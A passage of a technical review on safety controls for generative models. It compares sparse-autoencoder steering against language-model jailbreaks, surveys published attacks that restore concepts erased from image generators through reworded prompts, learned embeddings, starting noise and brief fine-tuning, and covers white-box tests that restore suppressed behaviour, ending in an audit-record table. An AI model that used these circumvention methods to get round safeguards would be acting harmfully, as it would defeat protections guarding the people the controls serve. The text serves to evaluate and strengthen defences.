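Sparse Representation Steering selects features by comparing pairs of prompts, one with the wanted attribute and one without. According to *Interpretable LLM Guardrails via Sparse Representation Steering* (2025), it raised refusals on Gemma-2-2b-it from 94% to 100%. Steering with an ordinary vector reached 99%, a difference of two prompts in a test of 200. Zero failures in 200 prompts is also compatible with a true failure rate of about 1.5%. The result on text quality may be more useful. On the paper's measure, grammatical errors rose from 0.462 to 0.636 with Sparse Representation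 Steering and to 1.050 with the ordinary vector. The first version of the paper does not test jailbreaks or over-refusal, the two problems that mattered most in 2024.

### Undoing the effect of a jailbreak

Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, ran much harder tests. Their method, context-conditioned steering, starts from the idea that a jailbreak changes how the model represents a harmful request even when the words of the request stay the same. They take a request on its own and the same request inside a jailbreak, and compare the feature values on the tokens that the two have in common. A statistical test picks out the features that shift consistently. If $\Delta_i$ is the average difference for feature $i$ (its value without the jailbreak minus its value with it), the edit is

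$$x' = x + \alpha \sum_{i \in S} \Delta_i\, d_i$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. The sum doesn't depend on the user's prompt, so the provider can compute it once and add the same vector every time. The live service then doesn't need the SAE at all. This removes a step that took 13 to 29 times as long as adding a vector, but it also means that the service no longer produces any feature values to log.

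They tested four models with 12 published jailbreaks, only five of which they had used to choose features. Safety in the next table is 100 minus the average harmfulness score of the responses. Usefulness is the average of the scores for exam knowledge, instruction-following and fluency. For the two vector methods, the table shows results at the strength that gave the highest safety without lowering any of those three scores by more than 10 points.

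| Safety / usefulness | Gemma-2 2B | Gemma-2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 53.9 / 74.2 | 56.2 / 84.4 | 67.5 / 84.2 | 53.3 / 84.7 |
| Reminder in the prompt | 60.1 / 74.8 | 63.8 / 84.2 | 77.3 / 84.2 | 64.1 / 85.1 |
| Ordinary steering vector | 60.4 / 70.5 | 70.1 / 80.7 | 67.4 / 84.2 | 57.3 / 80.8 |
| SAE features | 63.3 / 70.7 | 70.5 / 80.5 | 74.1 / 80.3 | 70.4 / 79.5 |
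| Latent adversarial training | 91.3 / 65.5 | 99.3 / 60.8 | 99.8 / 35.9 | 79.5 / 83.1 |

The ordinary vector is the average difference between activations with and without a jailbreak, computed without an SAE. Latent adversarial training fine-tunes the model to behave safely while an adversary disturbs its activations. It used about twice as much training data as the SAE method.

Assogba and colleagues also used PAIR, an attack in which another language model rewrites the prompt up to 20 times in response to the target's replies. PAIR has no access to the features or the vector. Against this attack, Llama's safety score was 17.3 without a defence. SAE steering raised it to 32.0 under the 10-point limit, and to 66.7 when they allowed losses of up to 25 points, which reduced usefulness from 84.5 to 71.4. With the ordinary vector, the safety score was only 18.3 under either limit. These results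 are good evidence that the features generalise beyond the jailbreaks used to choose them, but the experiment didn't test an attacker who knows which features the provider steers.

### Whether the cost has gone

The newer methods mostly preserve exam knowledge, at least at moderate strength. Phi-3 Mini lost 10 points on the exam at its milder setting, while the four models that Assogba and colleagues tested lost between 0.6 and 2.6 points under the 10-point limit. The comparison is rough because the models and safety measures differ, but the change is large enough to take seriously.

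The same settings also lowered instruction-following by 7 to 9 points. Over-refusal is harder to judge because results differ between experiments. In a test with about 16,000 harmless prompts per setting, Assogba and colleagues found that willingness to answer fell more slowly than instruction-following or fluency as safety rose. In the CorrSteer run, however, over-refusal was the main drawback.

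Near-complete protection still severely degrades the models' output. With no limit on performance losses, SAE steering reached safety scores of about 99 on all four models, but fluency fell from about 100 to between 0 and 20, leaving text too incoherent to give anyone harmful instructions.

### Prompts, ordinary vectors and fine-tuning

SAE steering now has a fairly consistent advantage over ordinary steering vectors, especially against unfamiliar jailbreaks. Its advantage over simpler controls is much less clear. On Llama, the reminder in the prompt was safer than SAE steering under the 10-point limit and reduced usefulness less. On Qwen, latent adversarial training was better than SAE steering on both safety and usefulness. On the other three models, it was far safer but reduced usefulness more, and its strength can't be adjusted after training. On all four models, an off-the-shelf moderation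 classifier that screened prompts also scored higher on safety than SAE steering under the 10-point limit.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), the broadest published comparison, reports even less favourable results. It compared ways of making two Gemma-2 models work 500 different concepts into their answers. A language model scored each answer from 0 to 2, with heavy penalties for losing fluency or ignoring the instruction. Prompting averaged 0.894, LoRA (a lightweight form of fine-tuning) 0.615, an ordinary steering vector 0.239 and SAE features 0.165.

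This benchmark tests whether a method can add a concept, and a method that does this poorly might still be good at suppressing one, such as nudity in a story. Wu and colleagues also steered only one SAE feature per concept, and its automatic label was often rather shallow. Assogba and colleagues usually needed tens or hundreds of features, and they think some of the earlier failures came from using only a handful. *Steering LLMs?* reports that SAEs with supervised feature selection and labelling perform close to LoRA on the same benchmark. This is a real improvement, but LoRA itself was well behind prompting in the original comparison.

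A provider might accept somewhat worse results in exchange for a control that outsiders can understand, but the best-tested method doesn't clearly offer one. Among the 25 top-ranked features that Assogba and colleagues used for Llama, one has a label that seems relevant, about freedom of speech. Others have labels about healthy drinks, musicians and Java code. All 25 became weaker inside a jailbreak, and 19 were never active there in the training examples, so the method mostly restores signals that the jailbreak had removed. An inspector couldn't tell from the list that it was a defence against jailbreaks. A system prompt is much easier to read, but reading it doesn't show whether the model will obey it.

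The usual measures of SAE quality don't help the inspector either. Across 13 SAEs for the same layer, Assogba and colleagues found no consistent link between steering results and either reconstruction accuracy or the number of active features. However, *Steering LLMs?* found that features selected only for interpretability were surprisingly good at causing what their labels described.

### What a deployer could put in a policy document

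A deployer running Qwen 2.5 7B with the vector that Assogba and colleagues tested could truthfully say that its service adds a fixed vector, built from a published list of features, at layer 19. It could add that in the researchers' test with 12 known jailbreaks, the average harmfulness score fell from 46.7 to 29.6 out of 100, while instruction-following fell from 80.2% to 72.8%. If the deployer modifies or replaces the model, or changes the system prompt or the vector's strength, it needs to rerun the test before quoting these numbers. The models in these experiments are small and date from 2024, so the figures may not carry over to the much larger models behind most commercial services.

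The control itself is easy to describe inaccurately. "We steer every token" would be false, because the code skips special tokens such as the markers between turns. Within the prompt, CorrSteer's code edits only the last token. "The refusal feature was held at 12" could be true of the method used on Phi-3 Mini, but not of context-conditioned steering, which shifts features without holding them at any value.

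The deployer could not claim that the model has lost its knowledge of a forbidden subject, or that users cannot obtain forbidden answers. It also could not call the control jailbreak-proof, because Qwen's safety score against the PAIR attack was 36.4 out of 100 under the 10-point limit.

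## Red-teaming with prompts and images

Most of the attack results so far come from developers testing their own defences. Outside teams have also attacked concept erasure in image generators since 2023, and have usually recovered the erased content. How much this should worry a provider depends on the access the attacker needed, because someone who types into a hosted service can do far less than someone who can feed the model numbers of their own choosing.

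### Seven methods that acted as input filters

In *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023) tested all seven erasure methods for Stable Diffusion that they knew of in September 2023. Five edited the model's weights. The other two, negative prompts and Safe Latent Diffusion, instead steered each picture away from the concept as the model generated it. All seven methods reduced the forbidden content when a prompt named it, but failed against an attacker who could give the model an invented word.

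An image generator first turns each word of a prompt into a list of numbers, called an embedding. It also accepts embeddings that match no real word. The attacker in this test had a copy of the erased model, some example pictures of the erased concept and moderate computing power, but could not change any weights. With these resources, the attacker found embeddings that often made the model produce the concept. Across ten kinds of object, a classifier recognised the erased object in 9.9% of pictures when the prompt named it and in 57.9% when the prompt used the attacker's embedding. The figure for the unmodified model was 77.9%. For Brad Pitt and Angelina Jolie, recognition rose from 8% to about two thirds.

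Pham and colleagues concluded that the erasure methods were probably acting as input filters. The erased models responded differently to a concept's name and to similar wording, but they could still draw the concept. Their evidence was that embeddings found on models from which Van Gogh's style had been erased also produced his style in the original Stable Diffusion, so the erased and original models still had much in common.

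The attack would be weak evidence about erasure if the example pictures had taught the model something new. Pham and colleagues tested this by training two models on handwritten digits, leaving one digit out of the second model's training data. The same technique worked much less well for the missing digit, so the example pictures can't explain all of the recovery, although the models were tiny and the task was very simple.

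### Prompts, embeddings and starting noise

*M-ErasureBench* (Weng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) measured how much an attacker gains from each kind of input. It used three methods to erase ten everyday categories, such as airplanes and dogs, from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Two of the methods, ESD and UCE, were among the seven from 2023. The third, Receler, trains the model to resist adversarial prompts.

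Weng and colleagues tested starting noise as well as text prompts and learned embeddings. In place of random noise, an attacker can use inversion to compute starting noise from which the model will regenerate an existing picture. For both embeddings and noise, they compared an attacker who had the erased model with one who had only the ordinary public version of Stable Diffusion. The table shows how often the erased object appeared. The unmodified model drew it 96.1% of the time when prompted with the object's name.

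| What the attacker supplied | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt naming the object | 26.5% | 18.5% | 15.0% |
| Adversarial prompt | 66.7% | 36.9% | 14.8% |
| Embedding learned on the public model | 41.2% | 35.7% | 12.4% |
| Embedding learned on the erased model | 91.1% | 90.4% | 56.0% |
| Starting noise from the public model, empty prompt | 57.3% | 95.2% | 79.0% |
| Starting noise from the erased model, empty prompt | 92.9% | 94.9% | 94.4% |

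Weng and colleagues call the attacks that use the public model "black-box" because the attacker never sees the erased model's weights. But the attacker must submit an embedding or a block of noise to the service, which an ordinary text box doesn't allow. A stronger version of the black-box embedding attack raised the rate to 74.0% for ESD and 54.2% for UCE but barely affected Receler.

Receler's training against adversarial prompts worked for prompts but gave almost no protection against attacks through the starting noise. These methods mostly change how the model responds to text. An invented embedding can lie far from any wording that the edit covered, and starting noise doesn't pass through the text encoder. With an empty prompt, the edit has no forbidden word to act on. Naming the object in the prompt made the noise attack less successful, presumably because the name triggered the defence.

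### Descriptions that avoid the name

Most users can't manipulate embeddings or noise, but anyone can describe a dog without writing "dog". *EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025) tested five erasure methods on 206 concepts with prompts that didn't name the concept. The prompts used synonyms, short descriptions and long descriptions written by ChatGPT. The next table shows how often the forbidden content appeared for three of the methods. "Unsafe content" covers seven categories, including sexual content, self-harm and hate.

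| | Objects, named | Objects, long description | Unsafe content, named | Unsafe content, long description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 94.3% | 76.8% | 52.9% | 39.4% |
| ESD | 10.3% | 38.3% | 19.5% | 29.3% |
| UCE | 17.4% | 26.2% | 37.6% | 33.3% |
| MACE | 1.4% | 29.5% | 18.6% | 34.5% |

After MACE erasure, the model still generated about one in 70 erased objects when prompts named them, but more than a quarter when long descriptions evoked them. With long descriptions, erasure reduced the rate of unsafe content only from 39.4% to 34.5%. These attacks require no technical skill and no access beyond a text box.

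The erasure scores for celebrities are much higher, above 97% for ESD, UCE and MACE on long descriptions, but they are almost no evidence of erasure because the unmodified model also failed to draw the right celebrity from 92.5% of those descriptions. A regulator who receives a table of erasure rates should also ask for the original model's results on the same test.

A more determined attacker can have a program search for wording that works. Yin, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, ran three such programs against their own method, S-GRACE, and several other methods hardened by adversarial training. S-GRACE let through no Van Gogh pictures, but each test used only 50 prompts, so a true rate of almost 6% could still produce that result. The programs' highest success rates were 14.8% for nudity, 38.6% for "violence" and 73.5% for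 "illegal activity". Even ordinary prompts for illegal activity succeeded 12.2% of the time. Hardening seems to work best for narrow concepts with a recognisable look, but many rules in a content policy don't cover concepts like that.

### Recovery without any prompt

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extended the starting-noise attack in *TINA*. Using white-box access, an empty prompt and a target image of the erased concept, they got eight weight-edited models to generate nudity in 71% to 98% of attempts. Some of those models had been edited with methods designed to withstand adversarial prompts. The researchers concluded that erasure cuts the link between words and images but leaves the visual knowledge in place.

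Five months later, the same group published a control test that weakened their own evidence. In *TINA+* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), they ran the March attack on an untrained network with random weights. A classifier still recognised Van Gogh's style in 60% of the resulting pictures and Taylor Swift in 88%. The March attack had recovered Van Gogh's style from erased models 44% to 80% of the time, which is hardly distinguishable from the untrained network's 60%. Much of the content evidently came from the attacker's own picture.

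The same problem affects the starting-noise results in *M-ErasureBench*. Weng and colleagues used ordinary inversion, which "recovered" Van Gogh from the random network in 48% of cases and Taylor Swift in 86%. The recovery rates above 90% that they report may therefore measure how well inversion copies a picture rather than how much of the erased concept the model retains.

The revised attack, TINA+, penalises solutions that don't behave like normal diffusion. It recovered nothing from the random network but still recovered Van Gogh's style from erased models 46% to 74% of the time, so the original conclusion survives in a weaker form. It also worked on PixArt, an image generator built on a transformer, where it recovered an erased parachute in 42 of 50 cases. For nudity, Xiang and colleagues compared it with attacks that work through the prompt:

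| Attack and the access it needs | MACE | AdvUnlearn | STEREO | Average of eight methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring-A-Bell: black-box, enters text | 6.3% | 2.1% | 8.4% | 25.7% |
| UnlearnDiffAtk: white-box search, enters text | 81.7% | 23.2% | 25.4% | 57.5% |
| TINA+: white-box search, enters starting noise | 93.2% | 92.4% | 97.5% | 91.7% |

AdvUnlearn and STEREO both train the model against adversarial text. They hold up much better than MACE against UnlearnDiffAtk, but not against TINA+.

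The figures in the bottom row are probably too high as a measure of explicit nudity. They rely on the detector NudeNet, and *VisualErase* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, reports that NudeNet often flags censored or non-explicit pictures. The control test also covered only Van Gogh and Taylor Swift, and a random network is a weak control because it can't draw anything. A better control would be a network trained on everything except Taylor Swift. That network might reproduce her face from suitable noise simply because it draws faces well, in which case a successful recovery would not show that a model had kept any information about her in particular.

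The percentages also overstate what an attacker gains from TINA+. To recover a nude picture, the attacker must already have one, and the result is very similar to it. Learned embeddings are more useful for making new material. Pham and colleagues found that these invented words could place the erased concept in new scenes about as well as embeddings do in the original model.

### Uploaded photographs

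None of these outside tests combines an uploaded photograph with a typed instruction, although that is how people misuse nudifiers.

The starting-noise results come closest. Weng and colleagues note that image editors often use inversion, so a service might compute starting noise from each upload with its own model. A user could then create the conditions in the last row of the *M-ErasureBench* table by uploading a picture, without white-box access. But the upload would already have to contain the forbidden content. Reproducing an existing intimate picture adds little harm, and the EU ban mostly does not cover such copies.

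The dangerous upload is a clothed photograph with a request to undress the person. Starting noise computed from a clothed photograph reproduces the clothes, so any nudity has to come from the model's response to the instruction. An edit or a control that acts on the instruction might therefore do better here than in the starting-noise tests. It might also do worse, because the photograph supplies a real person's face and body shape, which a text prompt can't. Only a test with uploaded photographs can show which is true, and such tests raise the legal problems of using real people's pictures.

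### Why old attacks are weak evidence for a new control

These results may understate what feature suppression can do. An SAE inside the denoising network reads activations as the picture forms, so in principle it could react to nudity from any source, including the starting noise. Weng and colleagues provide some indirect support with IRECE, a run-time control that locates the concept in the half-finished picture and replaces that region with fresh noise. Against the strongest noise attack, it cut the success rate from 92.9% to 35.1% for ESD, from 94.4% to 42.2% for Receler, and from 94.9% to 54.4% for UCE. Acting on the picture clearly helped where acting on the prompt had failed, though IRECE doesn't use an SAE and the object still returned in more than a third of pictures.

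Tian and colleagues' SAE method acts in the text encoder rather than on the image, so it has nothing to suppress when the prompt is empty. SAeUron acts inside the denoising network, but its features were chosen using text prompts and may not activate when the concept comes from the starting noise.

Few if any independent teams have published attacks designed against SAE-based controls for image generators. *TINA+*, *EMMA* and *M-ErasureBench* target only methods that alter the model's weights or add trained parts to it. The adversarial results for SAeUron, Concept Steerers and similar methods came from developers of SAE-based controls, who used attacks built for other defences.

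Static testing tries only existing attacks on a new defence. In an adaptive test, the attacker studies the defence and redesigns the attack to deal with it. The 2023 work by Pham and colleagues shows the difference. The standard embedding attack could not get around negative prompts and had similar trouble with Safe Latent Diffusion. On that test alone, these two would have looked like the only robust methods of the seven. Pham and colleagues then changed the attack to account for how each method steers the picture. Recognition of erased objects rose from 28.6% to 76.2% with negative prompts and from 23.0% to 79.5% with the medium setting of Safe Latent Diffusion. Those were the highest recovery rates of all seven methods.

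The example is close to feature suppression because both methods intervene while the model runs. An old attack can fail against such a method because the attack doesn't account for the intervention, even if many other inputs would defeat the method. Rerunning an attack program on the protected model is a better test than reusing old prompts, because the program can search for new ones. But its developers designed its search method for a different defence.

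Hardened weight edits have shown similar weaknesses. In the *TINA* comparison, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded against AdvUnlearn 23.2% of the time for nudity, while the embedding attack from 2023 succeeded 76.8% of the time. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that S-GRACE is also vulnerable to the embedding attack, although adversarial prompts rarely succeed against it. STEREO blocked every text-based attempt to recover Taylor Swift, but TINA+ succeeded 94% of the time.

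*VisualErase*, published in October 2026, has the best results yet. It retrains the model to turn pictures of the concept into harmless ones, both with and without a prompt. Seven attacks, including TINA+ and the 2023 embedding attack, succeeded 0% of the time for Van Gogh, at most 8% for Taylor Swift and at most 0.1% for nudity. This is progress, because one method now resists attacks through text, embeddings and noise. However, all seven attacks are older than the defence, and Xiang and colleagues designed it with those attacks in mind. The field's history gives good reason to wait for an attack designed for *VisualErase* before trusting the 0% figure.

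### Which attacks a provider should foresee

Recital 12's test of foreseeable circumvention without "significant technical modification" clearly covers text-only attacks. An ordinary user might try descriptions like those in *EMMA* after a blocked request.

Adversarial prompts are only slightly less foreseeable. Finding one may take programming skill and access to a model's weights, but a user only has to copy and paste it. An attacker without access to the weights of the company's model could search for a prompt on a public model and hope that it also works on the company's.

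When a service invites users to upload photographs, misuse of those uploads is as foreseeable as reworded prompts. Outside evidence is scarcest for uploads, so the provider would have to produce its own. Even good results from text-to-image tests can't replace that evidence.

An ordinary hosted service doesn't let users supply embeddings or starting noise, so the white-box rates for attacks through these inputs in *M-ErasureBench* and *TINA+* poorly predict what its users could do. The rates become relevant if the company lets users load their own embeddings, as some personalisation features do, or if its editor computes starting noise from uploads.

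Anyone who downloads an open model can supply both prompts and images. Pham and colleagues' attacker changed no weights, so the attack is hard to describe as a significant modification of the system, though no court or regulator has yet had to decide the question.

The results from plain descriptions and adversarial prompts matter most for the image company's hosted service. They come from weight edits to an image model from 2022, so the exact rates won't carry over to a newer model with feature suppression. But Wei and colleagues have published their prompts, so the company could run the same descriptions with its feature control on and off and report both rates.

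## Tests that try to restore the content from inside the model

A tester with white-box access can change a model's activations or weights instead of its prompts, embeddings or starting noise. The purpose is to find out whether a model that has stopped producing forbidden content, and still has its control in place, is still able to produce it, rather than to imitate a customer.

Comparing the model's output with the suppression on and off can show that the suppressed features affect whether the model produces the content. It can't show that the model needs those features to produce it, because the comparison covers only the internal process the model normally uses. To test whether the features are necessary, someone has to hold them at the values the company set and look for another way for the model to produce the content.

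### Restoring a behaviour while the suppression runs

Cui and colleagues ran this kind of test on small language models. They kept the weights, the prompt, the list of suppressed features and the values those features were set to fixed, and left the suppression code running. Their only change was to add a vector of limited size to the activation that came out of the suppression step. In the main version, the vector also had to avoid the directions that the encoder uses to read the suppressed features, so it couldn't switch them back on.

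They counted a case only if the original model showed the behaviour and the suppression removed it. Otherwise, a question the model had answered correctly all along would count as a recovery.

The test covered four settings. In the first, a small classifier reads a category, such as a person's profession, from the model's activations, and suppression makes the classifier miss it. In the second, suppression makes the model fail multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. In the third, GPT-2 Small, an old language model, has to finish a sentence with the right one of two names. In the fourth, the control holds refusal features at a high value, which stops the model from answering a harmful request.

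| Setting | Cases restored | Suppressed or held features afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Category read from activations | 74.9% on average | mean reactivation of 0.002 |
| Biology questions | 90 of 91 | no measured change |
| Choice of name | 37 of 37 | 1.6% reactivated |
| Harmful requests | 23 of 24 (95.8%) | drift of 0.131 |

The biology result is the clearest. The model still gave the right answer, even though a claim about the internal state of those features would have been exactly true.

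The result may also cover as few as four questions, because the 91 cases are different orderings of the answer options. The search also targeted the correct option, and a vector that pushes a model towards option B might do so whether or not the model retains the information that B is right. Running the same search for a wrong option would be a useful control. If that worked just as well, the test would have measured how easily the model can be pushed rather than what information it retains.

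In the refusal setting, drift measures how far the held features moved, relative to their size:

$$\text{drift} = \frac{\|z_S^{\text{restored}} - z_S^{\text{held}}\|}{\|z_S^{\text{held}}\|}$$

Here $z_S$ is the list of values for the chosen features. A drift of 0.131 is a movement of about 13%, so the features stayed only roughly at their set values. Nearly all of the movement was downwards, towards less refusal.

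But that movement doesn't explain the recovery. Cui and colleagues split each successful vector into parts and added the parts back one at a time. The part that changed the held features restored none of the 24 answers. The part that changed other SAE features restored two. The part that the SAE couldn't represent restored 23. The algebra of suppression shows that content could leak through the reconstruction residual, and this experiment found such a leak in a working model.

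Suppressing more features didn't stop the test from restoring the content. With 20 features suppressed, the test restored 42 of 45 answers. With 61, it restored all 64, but only eight resembled what the original model would have written, because suppressing so many features had badly damaged the model.

"Restored" here means that the response no longer opened with a refusal. In the main test, only 15 of the 24 responses resembled the original answer, and an automatic check of the openings classed four as partial refusals. On a second set of harmful prompts, the test removed the refusal in all 43 cases, but only 19 responses resembled the original. On a cautious reading, the test nearly always removed the refusal but brought back the original behaviour about half the time.

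The vectors were fairly small, about 5% of the size of the activation on the second set. In a check on six biology cases, the smallest vectors restored none, medium ones restored four, and larger ones restored all six. An auditor could therefore report the smallest change that restores a behaviour, which would be more informative than reporting only whether it can be restored.

### Using features to audit edited image models

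Features can also be used to test controls that someone else has applied to a model. *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* introduces SAE-Audit, which uses an SAE to examine image models whose weights have been edited to erase a concept. The researchers applied it to Stable Diffusion 1.4 with six erasure methods and 13 concepts: four objects, four artistic styles, four copyrighted characters or logos, and nudity.

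The researchers start with pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, such as the same scene with a cat or a dog. An SAE trained on the original model shows which features respond to the difference, and which of those responses the erasure has weakened. The researchers take 30 such features and compute the original model's average response on them. They then add that response, as one fixed direction per layer, to the erased model's activations while it draws scenes that weren't used to choose the features. The control adds the same values to 30 random features. As in the language-model test, a case counts only if the original model draws the concept and the erased model doesn't.

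The next table gives the percentage of cases in which a detector found the erased concept again, for six of the 13 concepts. A dash means there were too few suitable cases. ESD-x and ESD-u are versions of ESD that edit different parts of the network.

| Concept | ESD-x | ESD-u | UCE | SPEED | MACE | SDErasure | Highest control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 71 | 48 | 59 | 74 | 77 | – | 6 |
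| Cat | 74 | 10 | 76 | 72 | 62 | 81 | 6 |
| Bicycle | 100 | 100 | 100 | – | 100 | 81 | 44 |
| Seurat's style | 94 | 55 | 78 | – | 91 | 81 | 14 |
| Van Gogh's style | 12 | 0 | 15 | – | – | – | 0 |
| Pikachu | 9 | 3 | 0 | 21 | 6 | 25 | 3 |

The researchers counted a concept as recovered if its detection rate was at least 20 percentage points above the control and the difference was statistically significant. By that standard, the concept was recovered in 26 of the 28 combinations of method and concept involving objects or nudity, but in only 14 of the 39 involving styles or copyrighted material.

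These totals somewhat overstate the audit's success, because the researchers ran it twice, with different rules for choosing layers, and the table lists the better result for each combination. One rule alone recovered 22 of the 67 combinations, the other 37, and the two together 40. When the researchers rebuilt the test for cats and UCE, fixed every setting in advance and used new scenes, the detector found a cat in 7 of 48 pictures, against none for the control. That is far below 76%, although the detector found a cat in only 21 of 48 pictures from the original model in the same scenes. Human raters recognised a cat in 12 of 20 audited pictures and 2 of 20 controls. A small trial on a FLUX model with an erased dog breed gave 11 of 48 for the audit and 8 of 48 for the control, a very small difference.

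The researchers acknowledge a more basic problem: the added direction comes from the original model, so the test supplies some of the information it is meant to detect. When they added an early version of the cat direction to 40 prompts for dogs, the detector found cats in 29 of the pictures, compared with two when they added nothing. No prompt mentioned a cat, so the direction must have supplied the concept.

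The same worry weakened the starting-noise evidence, but SAE-Audit supplies much less than a whole picture. It adds the same direction at every position in the picture and for every prompt, so the direction contains no outline of a cat or a body, and the erased model has to produce the shape. This suggests that a good deal of the drawing ability survived the edit, and that the edit mainly weakened the signal that normally triggers it. But the test can't show how much of the ability the model kept, and some "recoveries" contained cat fur but no cat.

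Low scores are even harder to interpret. The researchers write that a null result is "never a certificate that the concept is gone". After ESD-x, the feature test brought back Van Gogh's style in 12% of cases, while the 2023 embedding attack, which learns from example pictures, brought it back in every case. Monet's style scored 0% after ESD-u, but 88% when the researchers added a direction they had computed without an SAE.

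### Undoing an erasure by further training

A cruder test is to change the model's weights and see whether the erased content returns. In *Erased or Dormant?*, Liu and Zhang (2025) erased ten kinds of object from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then briefly trained the resulting models to draw them again. After erasure with ESD, a classifier recognised the objects in 0.48% of pictures. Further training raised this to 76.68%, slightly above the original model's 74.88%. With UCE, the rate rose from 11.24% to between 48.80% and 58.25%, depending on the training method. In a timed test with one of the objects, each run took less than seven minutes on a single consumer graphics card.

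Van Gogh's style also returned quickly. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) describes lightly training the erased models for 100 steps on pictures in that style. Afterwards, four erasure methods kept the style out of only 1.5% to 18.5% of pictures, and a fifth kept it out of none. AdvUnlearn, which trains against adversarial prompts, kept it out of 72.5%.

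These results are good evidence that an eraser offers little protection against someone who wants to restore the concept, but weaker evidence that the concept remained in the model after erasure. People use the same kind of training to teach an image model about things it has never encountered, such as their own dog, from a few photographs, so a model that recovers a concept quickly could be learning it again from scratch.

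Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) largely avoid this problem in *Erased but Recoverable*. They fine-tuned erased models on four pictures of a dog, unrelated to the erased concept, and then retested them. The table shows the percentage of nudity prompts that produced a flagged picture before and after three common kinds of fine-tuning.

| Erasure method | Before | DreamBooth | LoRA | Custom Diffusion |
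|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 28 | 54 | 53 | 58 |
| ESD | 44 | 50 | 57 | 34 |
| Co-Erasing | 2 | 30 | 25 | 17 |
| ResAlign | 12 | 14 | 14 | 12 |
| SHACE | 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 |

Four pictures of a dog can't teach a model to draw naked people, so the ability must have survived the UCE and Co-Erasing edits. The detector also flags bare feet and armpits, so some of the increase may be harmless. The result also means a user could undo a safety edit by accident while customising a model for an innocent purpose.

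Li and colleagues' method, SHACE, erases a concept without changing the parts of the network that fine-tuning tends to preserve. With adversarial prompts, its failure rate rose from 14% to between 26% and 32%, compared with 54% to 77% for Co-Erasing. Li and colleagues say that neither SHACE nor any similar method can guarantee resistance to someone who deliberately trains the concept back in.

### Whether it matters if customers cannot do this

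A provider can reasonably reply that customers of a hosted service type prompts and upload pictures, but can't add a vector to layer 11 or retrain the weights. Anyone who can write arbitrary numbers into a network can make it do many things, so it isn't surprising that some numbers defeat a control. On this view, the recovery tests show that the control is incomplete, which the provider can concede, but they don't describe an attack that a customer could use. Cui and colleagues largely agree, calling their test a white-box diagnostic and warning against treating it as a deployable jailbreak.

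This reply is mostly right for a hosted service. A customer can change the activations through prompts, but only to values that some input can produce. Nobody has shown that an ordinary prompt can produce the changes that Cui and colleagues found. They also tried intervening closer to the input, by adding learned numerical inputs to the end of the prompt. This restored answers too, but it moved the refusal features much further from their set values. A provider that monitored those features might notice such an attack.

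Tests from inside a model can also indicate how vulnerable it is to attacks from outside. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) used eight methods to remove knowledge of hazardous biology from a Llama 3 model with eight billion parameters. They compared five attacks through the prompt with six that change activations or weights. Across 65 versions of the model, those more vulnerable to several of the internal attacks also tended to be more vulnerable to prompt attacks. Fine-tuning usually recovered more of the removed knowledge than the best prompt attack did, so it gave a cautious estimate of what an unfamiliar prompt might recover.

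A few of their results show that the estimate can be very cautious. The figures are percentages of biology questions answered correctly, where guessing would give 25%.

| Removal method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best attack on activations or weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 75 | 71 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 |
| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 |
| Representation rerouting | 26 | 28 | 66 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 |

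With representation rerouting, prompt attacks gained two points and internal attacks gained forty. RMU did better than rerouting against internal attacks but worse against prompts, so a method's rank against one kind of attack doesn't always hold for the other. TAR looks strongest, but the model it produced could barely write. For a hosted service, the prompt figure is a minimum because someone may find a better prompt, while the internal figure is closer to a worst case. None of the eight methods suppresses SAE features at run time, so the gap between prompt and internal attacks is unknown for that kind of control.

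Some hosted services also let customers fine-tune a private copy of the model. The reply fails there because the customer changes the weights. Fine-tuning on dog pictures, as Li and colleagues did, would be an ordinary request for such a service. Run-time suppression may also become less effective, because the provider trained its SAE on the original model's activations and the features may no longer match after fine-tuning. The provider would have to retest the control on each customised copy, or at least on a sample.

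The reply fails for open-weight models, because whoever downloads the model has every kind of access described in this section and can also leave out the suppression code. *CRISP* (2025) also lists open release among the cases where run-time suppression is of limited use. Weight edits take some work to undo, though seven minutes of training is not much. It is unsettled whether that much training would count as a "significant technical modification" under the EU ban.

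A regulator who wants evidence of removal needs to know what the model can produce, regardless of who the attacker is. If a company says that its model can no longer draw nudity, a well-controlled recovery refutes that claim, even if no customer could reproduce it. The company would do better to claim that its service doesn't produce nudity in a stated test, which the recovery wouldn't refute. The EU ban requires adequate safeguards, not removal, so a company with a hosted service rarely needs to make the stronger claim. That claim matters if the company plans to publish the weights, or if a regulator asks what would happen if someone stole them.

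Existing tests don't quite cover the image company's control, which suppresses features in an image model. Cui and colleagues tested feature suppression in language models, and SAE-Audit tested weight edits in image models. The company, or an auditor with the same access, could combine the two by keeping the nudity features suppressed and trying to restore nudity through the rest of the activation.

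How much such a test could prove would depend on its control. Using random directions as the control can show that disturbance alone doesn't explain the recovery, but not where the content came from. Finding that out would require a comparison with a similar model that was never trained on the forbidden content, as with the starting-noise attacks.

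## Checking that the control is genuine and was running

None of the tests described so far can show that the control runs in the image company's live service. The company could describe its control accurately, test it honestly, and still serve a million pictures without it, through carelessness or to save money.

### What an audit record would contain

An auditor must be able to identify every part of the control and tell when it acted. For large files, the record can hold a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the file. Altering even one bit of the file almost certainly changes the hash, so an auditor who later receives the file can confirm that it's the right one.

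The table shows an example record for one picture, with invented numbers. The control acts at each position of a 16-by-16 grid in each of 50 denoising steps, so it can make up to 12,800 edits.

| Entry | Specimen | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Version 4.2, hash 9f3c… | Execution |
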